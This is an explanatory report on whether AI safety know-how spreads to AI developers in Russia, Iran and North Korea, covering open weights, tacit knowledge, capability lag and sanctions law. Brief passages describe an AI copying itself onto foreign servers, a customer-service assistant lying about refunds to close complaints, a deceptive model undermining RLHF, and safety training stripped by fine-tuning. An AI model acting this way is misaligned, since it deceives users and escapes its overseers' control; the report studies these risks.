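# Whether AI safety knowledge reaches developers in Russia, Iran and North Korea

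## What the question is and why it matters

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems under the control of the people who build and use them, and how to prevent serious harm when that control fails. Much of the research comes from frontier developers (the few companies that build the most capable models) and from universities and institutes in close contact with them. Russia, Iran and North Korea are partly cut off from these groups. Sanctions separate many of their organisations from foreign suppliers and partners, and their own governments impose further restrictions, most severely in North Korea. Companies, institutes and state bodies in all three countries still work on AI, often with methods or whole models from abroad.

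Developers in Russia, Iran and North Korea may learn how to make AI models more capable without learning how to control them. Capability methods spread fast through papers, code and downloadable models. If isolated developers pick these up without the safety methods, the danger of an AI system escaping its makers' control is no longer confined to a handful of frontier companies. A system that copies itself onto foreign servers, or breaks into networks in pursuit of a goal nobody gave it, does the same damage wherever it was built. People who fear that AI could cause mass deaths or a lasting loss of human control therefore have reason to watch the least careful of the capable developers as well as the most advanced.

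If such developers get both halves, accidents become less likely, but a government also gains a system that obeys it more reliably, which it may want for surveillance or war. Iran's supreme leader called in October 2026 for more AI in the country's security apparatus, according to The National's *Iran's supreme leader calls for greater use of AI to strengthen security* (2026). If they get neither half, their own models are too weak to do much harm by escaping, and the concern becomes how they use other people's models.

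### Alignment and interpretability

Alignment is work on making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Suppose a shop trains a customer-service assistant by rewarding it each time a customer closes a complaint. The assistant may learn to tell customers that their refund is on its way, whether or not it is, because that gets them to close complaints. The training worked as designed, but the shop rewarded closed complaints when it wanted satisfied customers. Alignment researchers look for ways to specify the intended goal, train a model to pursue it, and check that the training succeeded.

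Interpretability researchers study what a model represents and computes by examining its internal activity. For example, if a bank's model rejects a loan application and gives low income as the reason, a researcher can check that explanation by recording the numbers that pass through the network as it processes the application. The researcher may find that the decision depended on the applicant's home district. With more powerful models, the same kind of check could show whether a system that behaves well in tests does so for reasons that will still apply outside them, although current methods reveal only part of what a model computes.

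These, together with safety testing (trying to provoke harmful behaviour before release) and safeguards such as filters on requests, make up safety know-how. The term includes the skill to apply the methods, which matters here because skill and methods spread differently.

### Four carriers

Published knowledge is what anyone can learn from papers, documentation and public code. In June 2026 researchers at North Korea's State Academy of Sciences published a paper on a handwriting recogniser. They had built a scaled-down version of GPT-2, a language model whose design OpenAI made public in 2019, and trained it on Korean text. Radio Free Asia's *North Korea unveils AI chatbot, but puts ideological control before innovation* (2026) reports the case and includes a caution from the South Korean analyst Kim Min-jung that the paper does not show that the researchers downloaded OpenAI's trained model.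 They may not have needed to, because a team can use a published design to build its own version from scratch. The method that reached North Korea in this case concerned AI capability, but a paper on teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests can reach the country in the same way.

Released artefacts are datasets, trained interpretability tools and model weights that people can download and use. The most important are the weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. A model is open-weight if anyone can download and run its weights. North Korea's first known chatbot, Fountain of Wisdom, is probably built on such a model. According to the Reuters story in Dunya News, *North Korea shows off AI chatbot at IT exhibition* (2026), the think tank 38 North studied television footage of the chatbot and judged that it was more likely to use a US or Chinese open-weight system, such as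 Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen, than a wholly domestic model. Kim Min-jung told Radio Free Asia that adapting such a model takes only a few older chips, and that the results of tens of thousands of advanced chips can cross a border "in a single file".

That file includes some safety training, because makers of chat models commonly train them to refuse certain requests and those refusals are part of the weights. It doesn't include the makers' test results, failed attempts or reasons for choosing one method over another. A developer who retrains the model on local data can weaken its refusals without noticing, and would need their own safety expertise to find out.

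Tacit knowledge is skill that nobody has fully written down, so people carry it with them and learn it by working beside someone who has it. An experienced tester, for example, knows when a good score looks suspicious and which of many training settings are worth worrying about. North Korea has tried to acquire skill this way. Kim Kwang Hyok, who directs the AI institute at Kim Il Sung University in Pyongyang, said in an interview relayed by The Moscow Times (2025) that the country was sending students, interns and researchers to Russia and other countries, though sanctions put "significant obstacles" in the way. In October 2026 the Russian and North Korean education chiefs agreed to expand their exchanges in AI, as Sokolin reported in *North Korean, Russian education chiefs agree to boost exchanges in AI* (2026). What students learn depends on their hosts, and a student will not learn to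 run a serious safety evaluation in a Moscow laboratory where nobody has ever run one.

Access to strong models is the newest way for safety knowledge to reach these developers. A strong model can explain a method, write the code for it, invent test questions and grade the answers, so it can stand in for some of the colleagues an isolated developer lacks. *North Korea shows signs of ramping up ChatGPT use* (Jung, 2025) reports that a North Korean propaganda outlet showed scholars learning about ChatGPT in February 2025, soon after OpenAI had banned accounts from the country. OpenAI can close accounts it detects because it runs ChatGPT as an online service, but Google and Alibaba cannot recall a downloaded copy of Gemma or Qwen from a computer in Pyongyang.

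### The developers

Russia has the largest AI industry of the three. Sber, the country's biggest bank, builds the GigaChat family of models and backs AIRI, a research institute in Moscow. Yandex, the biggest internet company, builds YandexGPT and the assistant Alice. *消失的大国* ("The vanished great power", 2026), an essay on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, cites an industry ranking that gives the Yandex browser with Alice 71 million monthly users. T-Bank, an online bank, develops models through its technology arm, T-Tech. Universities such as the Higher School of Economics, the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology and Skoltech train researchers and publish alongside the companies. Some Russian models are home-grown, and others start from foreign open weights.

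In Iran, universities and the state are the most visible actors. Sharif University of Technology in Tehran opened a centre for AI in the energy industry in November 2026, according to Press TV's *Sharif University launches energy AI center to boost industrial efficiency* (2026). A vice president for science, technology and the knowledge-based economy speaks for the government's programme. President Masoud Pezeshkian has pressed for practical results from it, most recently in December, according to Press TV's *Pezeshkian urges practical deployment of AI to boost productivity* (2026). At least one project comes close to safety testing. Sputnik's *Iran Develops Indigenous AI Vulnerability Testing Platform With Persian Mythology Twist* (2026) describes Haftkhan, a platform that trains its users to spot weaknesses in large language models.

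North Korean AI work takes place mainly in state institutes and universities. Kim Il Sung University's AI institute built Fountain of Wisdom with a Pyongyang software firm, Phurunhanul Trading Co, and the State Academy of Sciences does its own research. *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research* (Kim, 2024) dates an early AI program, Eunbyul, to 1998. A later 38 North study, summarised in Daum's *Despite ban, North Korea's global AI collaborations grow*, found that North Korean researchers kept working with foreigners despite an international ban on scientific collaboration.

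Two American lists affect what outsiders may share with organisations like these. One is the US Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals, or SDN list. The Treasury freezes any property under US jurisdiction that belongs to the people and organisations on it. US persons, including companies, citizens and residents, may not deal with them unless the Treasury permits it.

Anyone exporting goods, software or technology covered by US export rules to an organisation on the US Commerce Department's Entity List needs a licence. This is a lesser restriction than the SDN list because it does not forbid dealings in general.

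### How far behind the frontier

Maksut Shadaev, Russia's minister for digital development, told a technology forum on 26 November 2026 that Russian models meet the market's expectations for basic functions but trail the leading frontier models by an estimated six to eight months. The Russian business news agency ПРАЙМ reported his remarks in *Глава Минцифры оценил базовый функционал российских ИИ-моделей* (2026).

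Shadaev's estimate of six to eight months looks a little flattering. Earlier the same month, his ministry was giving a range of six to twelve months for large models, according to Сухоруков, in *Шадаев заявил о "супердинамике" внедрения ИИ в России*. Anton Frolov, who runs generative AI at Sber, said in an October interview that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese models and perhaps twelve behind the top American ones, as Фещук reported in *В Сбербанке сообщили о темпах и основных векторах развития ИИ-моделей в России* (2026). Frolov added that Russian models had reached the level AI was at when the year began, which in October would make the gap about nine months. Herman Gref, the head of Sber, also put the gap with China at about six months at a company conference in September, according to Говорит Москва's *Герман Греф заявил об отставании российских нейросетей от китайских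 моделей ИИ*. Shadaev's estimate therefore fits Sber's view of the gap with China, but Sber puts the gap with the top American models at nearer a year.

All of these estimates come from people with a stake in the answer, and the news reports cite no benchmark for them. A minister has reason to make the gap look small, and a company short of chips has reason to mention the shortage. Six months to a year is a reasonable estimate of the gap, and the upper end is more likely when the comparison is with the best American models.

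Russian specialists mostly expect the gap to last or grow. Gref feared that it would persist because the winners are those who can run many experiments in parallel, which takes computing power. Participants at an information-security conference in September agreed that the shortage of computing power would widen the gap, according to BFM.ru's *Директор по развитию ИИ в «Яндексе»: неравный доступ к вычислительным мощностям* (2026). In Говорит Москва's *Эксперт предупредил о рисках для РФ из‑за отставания в сфере ИИ* (2026), Vladimir Rubtsov, a junior researcher at a Russian non-profit, argues that more computing power allows more experiments, which yield a stronger model, which then helps to program and automate the next round. The essay on 虎嗅网 supports this pessimism, describing Russian supercomputers that still run on Nvidia chips from before the heavy sanctions, and a domestic chip industry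 several generations behind.

However, open-weight models limit how far a country can fall behind in this way. A developer who can still download them, and has the hardware to run them, need not trail the best one by much more than the time it takes to adapt it.

This report has no such figure for Iran. Press TV's *Iran ranks among world's top 14 nations in AI knowledge creation* (2026) reports a June 2026 claim by the vice president for science that Iran is among the top 12 to 14 countries in AI "knowledge creation". That ranking doesn't measure Iran's lag in months, and a country can publish many papers without training one large model. Any estimate of the lag is therefore a guess, but a longer one than Russia's would be reasonable for a country under heavy sanctions and, since February 2026, caught up in a regional war.

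North Korea's lag depends on whether we measure what its researchers can build unaided or what they can run. The lag in building is probably years. Fountain of Wisdom appeared in public about four years after ChatGPT, and the handwriting paper used a design that was seven years old, though the paper is weak evidence because a small old design may be the sensible choice for reading handwriting. The lag in what they can run depends on the age of the last good model file they obtained, and could be months. Hardware then becomes the limit. 38 North noted that North Korea lacks the large data centres that the most advanced models need, and a defector in NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI* named international exchange and internet access as obstacles alongside high-performance hardware.

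### Why the lag bears on the danger

A lag in capability buys time, and a little arithmetic shows how much. Say that a frontier developer builds the first model with some dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks unaided, and that an isolated developer matches it *c* months later. Frontier researchers need *d* months to find a workable safeguard, and the safeguard needs another *s* months to reach the isolated developer and come into use there. The isolated developer then runs a dangerous model without the safeguard for

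*d* + *s* − *c* months,

or not at all if the sum is zero or less. Take a lag of twelve months, a safeguard found after three and a further six for it to travel: it arrives three months early. Now let the developer download an open-weight model with the same ability after only four months. With the other numbers unchanged, there are five months of exposure.

The figures are invented, but they illustrate that safety know-how has to reach Moscow or Tehran no later than the abilities it is meant to control. The worst case is when model weights spread quickly and safety skills spread slowly. If nobody at the receiving end works on safety, *s* has no upper limit, and if frontier developers never find a safeguard that works, there is nothing to send.

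There is good reason to worry more about frontier developers than about those a year behind. Any disaster would more likely happen at the frontier first, and by the time a developer who is behind has a dangerous model, others will have stronger ones to defend themselves with. But developers who are behind are still a concern, because a model's ability to do harm depends on what it can do as well as on how far it trails the best models, and defences protect only those who have installed them.

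Where the models are used also matters. Церковный (2026) reported in *Шадаев* that Russia expects to register at least two "sovereign" models in spring 2027 and wants such domestic systems to have priority in schools, health care, public administration and critical information infrastructure. A model that misbehaves in these settings can do damage without escaping. Testing it properly beforehand takes computing power, which draws on the same short supply of chips that Sber and Yandex need to catch up.

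## Three answers to the question

Safety knowledge may reach isolated developers as easily as capability methods do (the parity view), or it may reach them later and in less detail (the lag view). It may also hardly need to reach them, because the foreign models they adapt have already had safety training (the inheritance view). All three views are reconstructions, with premises drawn mostly from writing on other subjects, such as lasers, nuclear weapons or the training of chatbots.

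### The parity view

Researchers use the same places to publish methods for making models refuse dangerous requests and methods for making them more capable, often with the code. Someone who can use one kind of paper can usually use the other, since both require much the same tools, chips and training. In the most important case, a single technique both makes models more capable and makes them refuse dangerous requests.

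That technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People look at pairs of answers from a model and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving every answer a score. In the usual version, if two answers score *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that people prefer the first is

1 / (1 + *e*^(*b* − *a*)),

which comes to 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when the first answer is two points ahead. The developer then trains the original model to write answers that score highly. The mathematics is the same whether people preferred an answer for being useful or for leaving out the recipe for a nerve agent.

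All the leading laboratories use RLHF, according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each said publicly that they do. They have commercial reasons to use it. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that RLHF makes a model more helpful and less likely to insult people, which companies want whether or not they worry about catastrophe. A Moscow bank that wants a chatbot for its customers has the same reasons. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give RLHF as an example of safety work that also improves performance. They count this overlap among the risks of cooperating with a rival, but it is also a reason to expect the technique to spread without cooperation.

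Interpretability is a harder case for the parity view because it does little to sell a chatbot. But Neel Nanda, in *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025), calls it an unusually easy field to learn alone, with plenty of teaching material, modest computing needs and quick feedback. Nanda advises beginners to spend at most a month on the basics before moving on to small projects. One exercise teaches steering, which means changing a model's output by strengthening or weakening something inside it. The learner runs 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones through a small model such as GPT-2 Small, then subtracts the average internal activity for the sad prompts from the average for the happy ones. Adding the difference back while the model writes should make its answers more cheerful. Learning to do this doesn't require a visa or a large cluster of chips.

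The parity view depends on the premise that people who acquire these techniques use them for safety. RLHF shows why that is doubtful. Any safety it adds comes from people's comparisons of a model's responses, and the algorithm runs just as well if a developer pays them to judge only helpfulness. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) finds that small amounts of safety data can improve refusals with little loss on standard benchmarks, although too much makes a model refuse harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. A developer therefore still needs a reason to include safety data, though a modest one is enough.

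Safety methods also differ in how easily they spread, and RLHF, which spreads most easily, may help least with the most dangerous models. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* notes that RLHF does not scale to sufficiently superhuman systems, and that a model that became deceptive early in training could undermine it.

### The lag view

The lag view holds that safety know-how is more often tacit or unpublished than capabilities know-how, and that much of it requires access to the strongest models. It also holds that developers can skip this know-how and still have a working product.

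The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea that scientists have tacit knowledge, and the sociologist Harry Collins showed how much can depend on it. *The TEA Set* (Collins 1974) followed the spread of a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. Seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had taken on someone who knew how to build it. Anyone who had built the simpler version could make another in a few days.

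In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins later explained one of the failures. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. That made the wire to the top electrode too long, so its inductance was too high and the laser would not work. People who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. Other gaps in the literature were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article contains enough to show you have done the thing, but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it".

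In a later case, Russian physicists had knowledge that the West lacked. Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had reported for about twenty years that vibrations in sapphire crystals die away very slowly, a property physicists express as a high quality factor, or Q. The group had measured values of up to 400 million, while nobody outside Moscow had measured much above 50 million. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes how a team from Glasgow visited Moscow for a week in 1998, then hosted a Russian colleague, and still failed to reproduce the high values. On the colleague's second visit, in June 1999, they measured a Q above 100 million. They had learned to hang the crystal on a very short thread and to grease the thread with lard or with skin oil from behind an experimenter's ear. The lesson they valued most was patience. They had been inclined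 to accept a reading once several runs agreed, whereas their visitor would make tiny adjustments for days before believing it.

Nuclear weapons are the case with the highest stakes. A chapter of *Knowing Machines* by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, written with Graham Spinardi, describes how Soviet scientists set out to copy the American plutonium bomb from a detailed diagram and description that the spy Klaus Fuchs had supplied. Copying the bomb took them four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Britain took five, even though more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory. The second American weapons laboratory, Livermore, had access to Los Alamos's documents but poor relations with its staff. Its first two tests fizzled, partly because it had chosen a new design.

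Designing a bomb was easier than these delays suggest, because the Soviet and British programmes also had to produce their own plutonium, as MacKenzie acknowledges. Both programmes succeeded, so a lack of tacit knowledge slowed these determined governments but did not stop them.

### Tacit knowledge when the product is code

A downloaded program is an exact copy, so a laboratory using one avoids the assembly errors possible when building a laser, such as placing a capacitor too far from its electrode. Collins lists "turnkey" packaging as one way a difficult procedure becomes routine, and much safety research is now packaged this way. For example, researchers release finished sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to split a model's internal activity into many separate, more readable features. Training a good one takes skill, but Nanda tells beginners that they need only write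 code that uses one.

However, nuclear weapons designers worked with code too. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the weapons laboratories, whose simulation programs had up to a million lines. The designers said that the programs left out important physics and sometimes gave the right answer for reasons nobody understood. Knowing which outputs to trust took judgement, and a new designer needed about five years to become useful. MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* puts the number of fully experienced American designers at a few dozen at most. One interviewee recalled that when the United States suspended nuclear tests for three years from 1958, people began to believe their calculations, especially the younger staff once their older colleagues had left.

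Some of these witnesses had an interest in saying that judgement mattered, because they were arguing against a permanent test ban. But MacKenzie notes that the minority who favoured a ban agreed that it did. Iraq's experience also suggests that judgement matters. Iraq bought specialised equipment and obtained relevant programs, but by 1991 it still had no bomb. Its main weakness was a shortage of skilled people, although an Israeli air raid on its reactor in 1981 had also set it back.

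The literature on tacit knowledge therefore applies in part to AI safety, where judging a result is harder to pass on than running a method. A team in Tehran that downloads a safety test can run it the same afternoon, but if the model passes, the team still has to decide whether the model is safe or the test was too easy. Collins's laser builders didn't have this problem, because they could tell whether their laser worked. In the sapphire experiments, mistakes nearly always made the result worse, so a high reading was hard to get by accident. Mistakes in safety testing have the opposite effect, because a clumsy tester finds few faults and the model looks better than it is.

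Capability work also involves tacit knowledge. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022) examined how models like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, spread to other developers. It found that expertise was the biggest obstacle after computing power, and that a core team needed at least two years of combined experience in training models with billions of parameters. The lag view requires that safety work depend more on tacit skill than capability work does, and studies of lasers and bombs cannot establish that. The best argument for this difference is that capability work gives clearer feedback. A team whose training run has gone wrong can see it in poor benchmark scores and try again, so it can learn without a teacher, while a team whose safety test missed something may never find out. This fits Nanda's advice that beginners can quickly pick up coding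 and experiments by themselves but develop research taste, the sense of which ideas are promising, much faster with a mentor.

Strong models may narrow the gap. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes language models that infer the unspoken rules behind experts' decisions and write them down as steps for novices to follow. This seriously challenges the lag view because it turns tacit knowledge into text. But the method needs a record of the experts' decisions, and the best records of safety testing are probably inside the frontier companies. Public attempts to repeat experiments can also reveal hidden skill. *Replication after Collins*, a study of psychologists at work, finds that repeating an experiment forces researchers to think about what counts as the same experiment and how much depends on skill.

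### Access to strong models, and the option of skipping safety

Frontier companies have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and outsiders often lack the computing power and money to study training methods as well as company researchers can. This only partly supports the lag view, because a professor at Oxford can't inspect an unreleased model either, and an isolated developer can study the internals of open-weight models. Outsiders are at the greatest disadvantage with problems that appear only in the strongest systems, because they can't study those problems until a comparable model comes out.

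The lag view depends most on the premise that a developer can leave safety out and still have a working product, in which case the lag can last indefinitely. If products needed safety to work, isolated developers would eventually catch up by building the missing skills themselves, as Soviet bomb designers did.

Developers have more reason to skip safety work if it makes their models less capable. Researchers call this loss of capability a safety tax or alignment tax. *Safety Tax* (2025) tested for it in models trained to reason through problems at length. Reasoning training made the models less safe, and safety training afterwards restored their safety but made them worse at reasoning. A developer judged on mathematics scores would therefore have a motive to skip the safety training. But *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that studies of the tax measure different things and do not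 justify assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

The safety methods that need the fewest resources therefore probably spread almost as well as capability methods, while more demanding ones spread more slowly. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) makes a similar point about developers in general, who are more likely to adopt a safety technique if it is simple to add and does little harm to capability. Extra work and lost capability will both hurt a company with few chips more than a frontier developer.

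### The inheritance view

On the inheritance view, most safety reaches isolated developers through the foreign open-weight models they adapt, so the conduct of the upstream developer, the company that trained the original model, matters most. That company is increasingly likely to be Chinese. In September 2025 Nanda recommended Alibaba's Qwen3 as the default model family for people learning interpretability. Developers under sanctions have more reason to choose a Chinese model than those learners, who could legally have used an American one.

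The view holds only if isolated developers mostly adapt existing models instead of training their own, and if the upstream developer trained the model to avoid the harms that matter. Neither condition is certain. The view depends most on a third condition, that the safety training survives adaptation.

There is good reason to doubt that AI safety knowledge reaches developers in Russia, Iran and North Korea. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* notes that people can remove RLHF safety training fairly easily by fine-tuning the model (training it further on new data) or deleting selected neurons. The experiments in *Safety Tax* are more worrying here because the researchers were only training the models to reason better, and safety declined as a side effect.

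One possible explanation is that safety training often changes a model only superficially. *EvalSafetyGap* calls this the shallow alignment hypothesis, which holds that some kinds of training after the main stage change refusals more readily than they change the model's knowledge or reasoning. In certain models, researchers have traced refusals to a few components. The survey warns against concluding from this that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end.

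Upstream developers could also start teaching safety earlier. *Alignment Pretraining* adds synthetic text to the data used in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, and finds that this improves alignment and complements later safety training. If safety learned during pretraining proved harder to remove, the case for the inheritance view would be much stronger.

Even then, checking what survives local retraining takes safety expertise, so a shortage of that expertise can be a problem for the inheritance view as well as the lag view.

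### What "as readily" means

A useful test compares how long safety and capability methods take to go from publication to first documented use by an isolated developer. Safety know-how spreads as readily as capability methods if safety methods typically take no longer. The methods compared must be of similar age and taken up by the same developer to the same depth. Depth matters because citing a paper is much easier than acting on it.

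| Depth of use | What counts | Example: sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | The developer cites or explains the method | A review article describes them |
| Borrowed use | The developer runs someone else's code or trained tool | A team loads a downloaded autoencoder made for an open-weight model |
| Reproduction | The developer applies the method to its own model | A team trains an autoencoder on a model it built |
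| Reliance | The results change what the developer does | A company delays a release because of what the features showed |

In the earlier arithmetic, *s* was the time a safeguard takes to reach an isolated developer and come into use. That corresponds to the lower rows of the table, because citing research on a safeguard does not protect anyone unless developers also use the safeguard.

A measure of adoption lag must include methods that nobody has adopted. If three safety methods came out 24 months ago and a developer has adopted only one, after six months, counting that method alone gives a lag of six months. Counting all three gives a median lag of at least 24 months, which is still growing. If the same developer adopted three capability methods after five, eight and twelve months, the median for those is eight months, so leaving out the two unadopted safety methods would make it look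 as if the developer adopts safety methods faster than capability methods.

RLHF counts as a safety method only where the developer reports using it to reduce harm. Otherwise it counts as a capability method. Downloading a model that already refuses dangerous requests doesn't count as using a safety method. The relevant measurement for the inheritance view is how many of those refusals remain after the developer has adapted the model.

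Documented use can come well after actual use. Rethink Priorities found that DeepMind produced Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3. The Gopher paper did not appear until 2021, about nine months later by Rethink Priorities' estimate, so someone relying on publications would have recorded a much longer lag. Meta took 23 months to release OPT-175B, a model as good as GPT-3 whose weights researchers could request. DeepMind and Meta were both rich and free to buy chips, so these figures are a rough lower bound on how long an isolated developer would have needed at that time. Secrecy may also affect safety and capability work differently. A bank may advertise its safety testing to please a regulator, while a military laboratory publishes neither its safety work nor its capability work.

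MacKenzie warns against treating the length of a weapons programme as a measure of its difficulty, because length also depends on urgency, money, equipment and skill. Comparing methods within one developer removes some of these differences. Differences in urgency remain, and they should, because on the lag view a lack of urgency about safety explains much of the delay.

### Where the views part

The parity view would gain support if Russian laboratories applied new interpretability methods to their own models as soon as they applied new training recipes, and the lag view would gain support if they cited both promptly but reproduced only the recipes. Other relevant evidence is whether developers who use RLHF ask people to compare answers for harm, and whether safety research suffers more than capability research when experienced people emigrate or lose contact with foreign colleagues. If safety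 research does not suffer more, tacit knowledge explains little of any difference between the two fields.

Assessing the inheritance view requires knowing how many of the models in use began as foreign weights, what safety training those weights contained, and how much of it remained after local retraining.

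## What sanctions forbid, and who is shut out of conferences

A researcher at a sanctioned institute in Moscow can lawfully read nearly every paper on AI safety and download its code, but may be unable to present at a leading conference, take a grant from an American foundation or open an account with OpenAI. Different rules cover reading, receiving services, receiving money and using hosted models, and the rules for reading are the loosest. If the lag view is right, this is unfortunate for safety, because sanctions restrict the contacts through which people learn the skills that papers convey worst.

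Restrictions also depend on the employer, because the SDN list names particular organisations. Two laboratories in the same city can therefore face very different restrictions. The United States put Sber on the list in April 2022, Skoltech that August, and AIRI on 23 August 2024, in a round of sanctions against nearly 400 people and organisations. In *As Russia Feels Effects of Multilateral Sanctions Campaign, Treasury Takes Further Action*, the U.S. Department of the Treasury gives as grounds that AIRI does AI research and "has developed neural networks related to unmanned vehicles", and describes the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology as already under sanctions. Yandex is not on the list. In Iran and North Korea the employer matters less, because US embargoes forbid most exports of goods and services to anyone in either country.

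### Published work

US export controls cover technical information as well as goods, so in principle emailing someone a training recipe could need a licence. Two exclusions in the Commerce Department's regulations exempt most research. The first covers published information and software, meaning anything the public can obtain and freely pass on. This includes preprints, public code and manuscripts submitted to a journal or conference for publication. The second covers fundamental research, which is work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily shared and which the researchers haven't agreed to restrict for reasons of commercial secrecy or national security. A university team that intends to publish can therefore discuss unfinished results with a visitor from Moscow without breaching export controls. A company that keeps its safety tests secret can't rely on either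 exclusion.

In January 2025 the Commerce Department applied the same principle to model weights, issuing a rule that controlled exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted weights that anyone could download. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

Treasury sanctions have a separate exemption for books, films and other informational materials. Most of these sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the president block dealings with foreign countries and people. The Berman Amendment of 1988 stops the president from using that power against informational materials, and Congress widened it in 1994 to cover any format or medium. The exemption also applies to the Treasury's sanctions on AIRI, because the order behind them rests on the same statute.

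The Treasury reads the exemption as protecting works that already exist. An American can send AIRI a finished textbook on interpretability, but writing one at AIRI's request could be a prohibited service.

These protections apply regardless of subject. A paper on detecting deception in a model can go to Tehran as freely as one on making the model faster, so the law supports the parity view for published knowledge.

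### Peer review, advice and training

Peer review and editing are harder to classify, since they involve some work for the author. In 2003 the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) ruled that American journals needed permission to edit papers from embargoed countries. It reversed the ruling in 2004. The reversal let journals of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) continue reviewing and copy-editing papers from Iran, Iraq, Cuba, Libya and Sudan, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*.

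Even after the reversal, substantially rewriting or restructuring a paper, or writing it jointly with a sanctioned party, could count as a prohibited service, according to a timeline in Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). After publishers sued, OFAC relaxed the rules further in December 2004. It issued general licences, which are standing permissions that nobody has to apply for, covering most ordinary publishing with Iran, Cuba and Sudan.

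A reviewer is therefore allowed to tell an Iranian author that a safety test looks too easy. Spending a month helping the author design a better one would teach the author far more, but it is legally riskier. The Glasgow physicists who struggled to measure sapphire needed this kind of hands-on help, and got it by working beside a colleague from Moscow. An American would need a licence to give AIRI the same help today.

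The rules can also cover Russian companies that are not on the SDN list. Since September 2024 the Treasury has barred US persons from providing IT consultancy and design services to anyone in Russia, with some exceptions. An American firm that advised Yandex on safeguards for its assistant Alice could well fall under that ban.

### Grants and fellowships

An American foundation can't fund a project at AIRI or Skoltech without a licence. AIRI's employees are not on the sanctions list, but a grant for their work there would benefit the institute. A Russian with no tie to a listed organisation can legally receive a grant in many cases, but getting the money to them is difficult. In March 2022 Visa and Mastercard suspended their operations in Russia, and the EU cut several large Russian banks off from SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments.

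Soon after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a Russian machine-learning researcher working on AI safety reported online that a funder had cancelled their grant and asked for the unspent money back. Another person in the discussion attributed the cancellation to legal obligations and expected a different donor to step in. By 15 March the researcher no longer had to return the money but was still looking for a job. It isn't clear which rule, if any, required the cancellation. A funder with no sanctions lawyer might have cancelled even if no rule required it, because the rules were changing so fast that month.

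Fellowships fall under the restrictions on both money and services, because the host pays a stipend and provides a mentor. Many also require a visa. A Russian who has moved abroad and left a listed employer can usually accept a fellowship, so in practice these programmes are more open to emigrants than to people still working in Moscow.

Since April 2022 the EU has banned support from EU or national programmes for organisations in Russia that are more than half publicly owned or controlled, including state universities. Under Russian law, people can also be prosecuted for taking part in the work of a foreign organisation that the government has declared "undesirable".

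### Platforms and hosted models

GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where most AI researchers share code, has applied sanctions differently in Iran and Russia. In 2019 it restricted accounts in Iran, cutting users off from private repositories and paid services. After about two years of negotiations with OFAC, it announced in January 2021 that it had a licence to offer developers in Iran its full service. In April 2022 it suspended accounts linked to sanctioned Russian companies, including that of Sber's AI laboratory, but kept the site open to Russian developers in general.

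After a laboratory's account is suspended, its staff can still publish code from personal accounts and download public repositories.

Hugging Face, an American company that runs the main public library of AI models, has been more permissive. It has continued to host models from Yandex and from Sber and T-Bank, which are both on the SDN list. One possible legal justification is that a finished model file is informational material, like a book, and is therefore covered by the exemption. Even then, storing and distributing the file for a sanctioned bank for free is harder to defend. An isolated developer can download the same weights, datasets and ready-made sparse autoencoders from the site as anyone else.

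Frontier developers' policies often exclude people whom the law would let them serve. OpenAI leaves Russia, Iran and North Korea off its list of supported countries, and in July 2024 it began blocking traffic to its programming interface from unsupported places. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its restrictions to companies that are more than half owned by firms from unsupported countries, wherever those companies operate. Users can get round some of these restrictions with foreign phone numbers, resellers or a virtual private network (VPN), which hides where a user is, but a laboratory that wants to publish its results has more to lose by evading them.

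The EU's nineteenth package of sanctions against Russia, adopted in October 2025, forbids European companies to provide AI services and high-performance computing to the Russian government or to organisations established in Russia. These services include access to models and to platforms for training and running them. Unlike the SDN list, this ban covers Yandex as well as Sber. A French developer can't sell either company access to a hosted model, but both can still download the open-weight models that French developers have already released.

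Losing hosted models hurts both capability and safety work, since engineers in both use them to write and debug code. Safety researchers also can't study how the strongest closed models fail without querying them. Many published safety tests use a hosted American model to judge whether an answer is harmful, so a team in Moscow has to substitute another judge, which makes the team's scores hard to compare with anyone else's. A good open-weight model can do the judging, but someone has to check that it judges the same way as the hosted one.

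The Russian government also blocks access. In June 2025, Russian internet providers began throttling sites that use Cloudflare, an American company that delivers web pages for a large share of the internet. Cloudflare reported that users in Russia could often load only the first 16 kilobytes of a page. That may be enough for a paper's abstract, but not for the full paper or a model file. Many technical users get around such blocks with VPNs, which the government also tries to suppress. Like the export rules, these restrictions apply regardless of subject.

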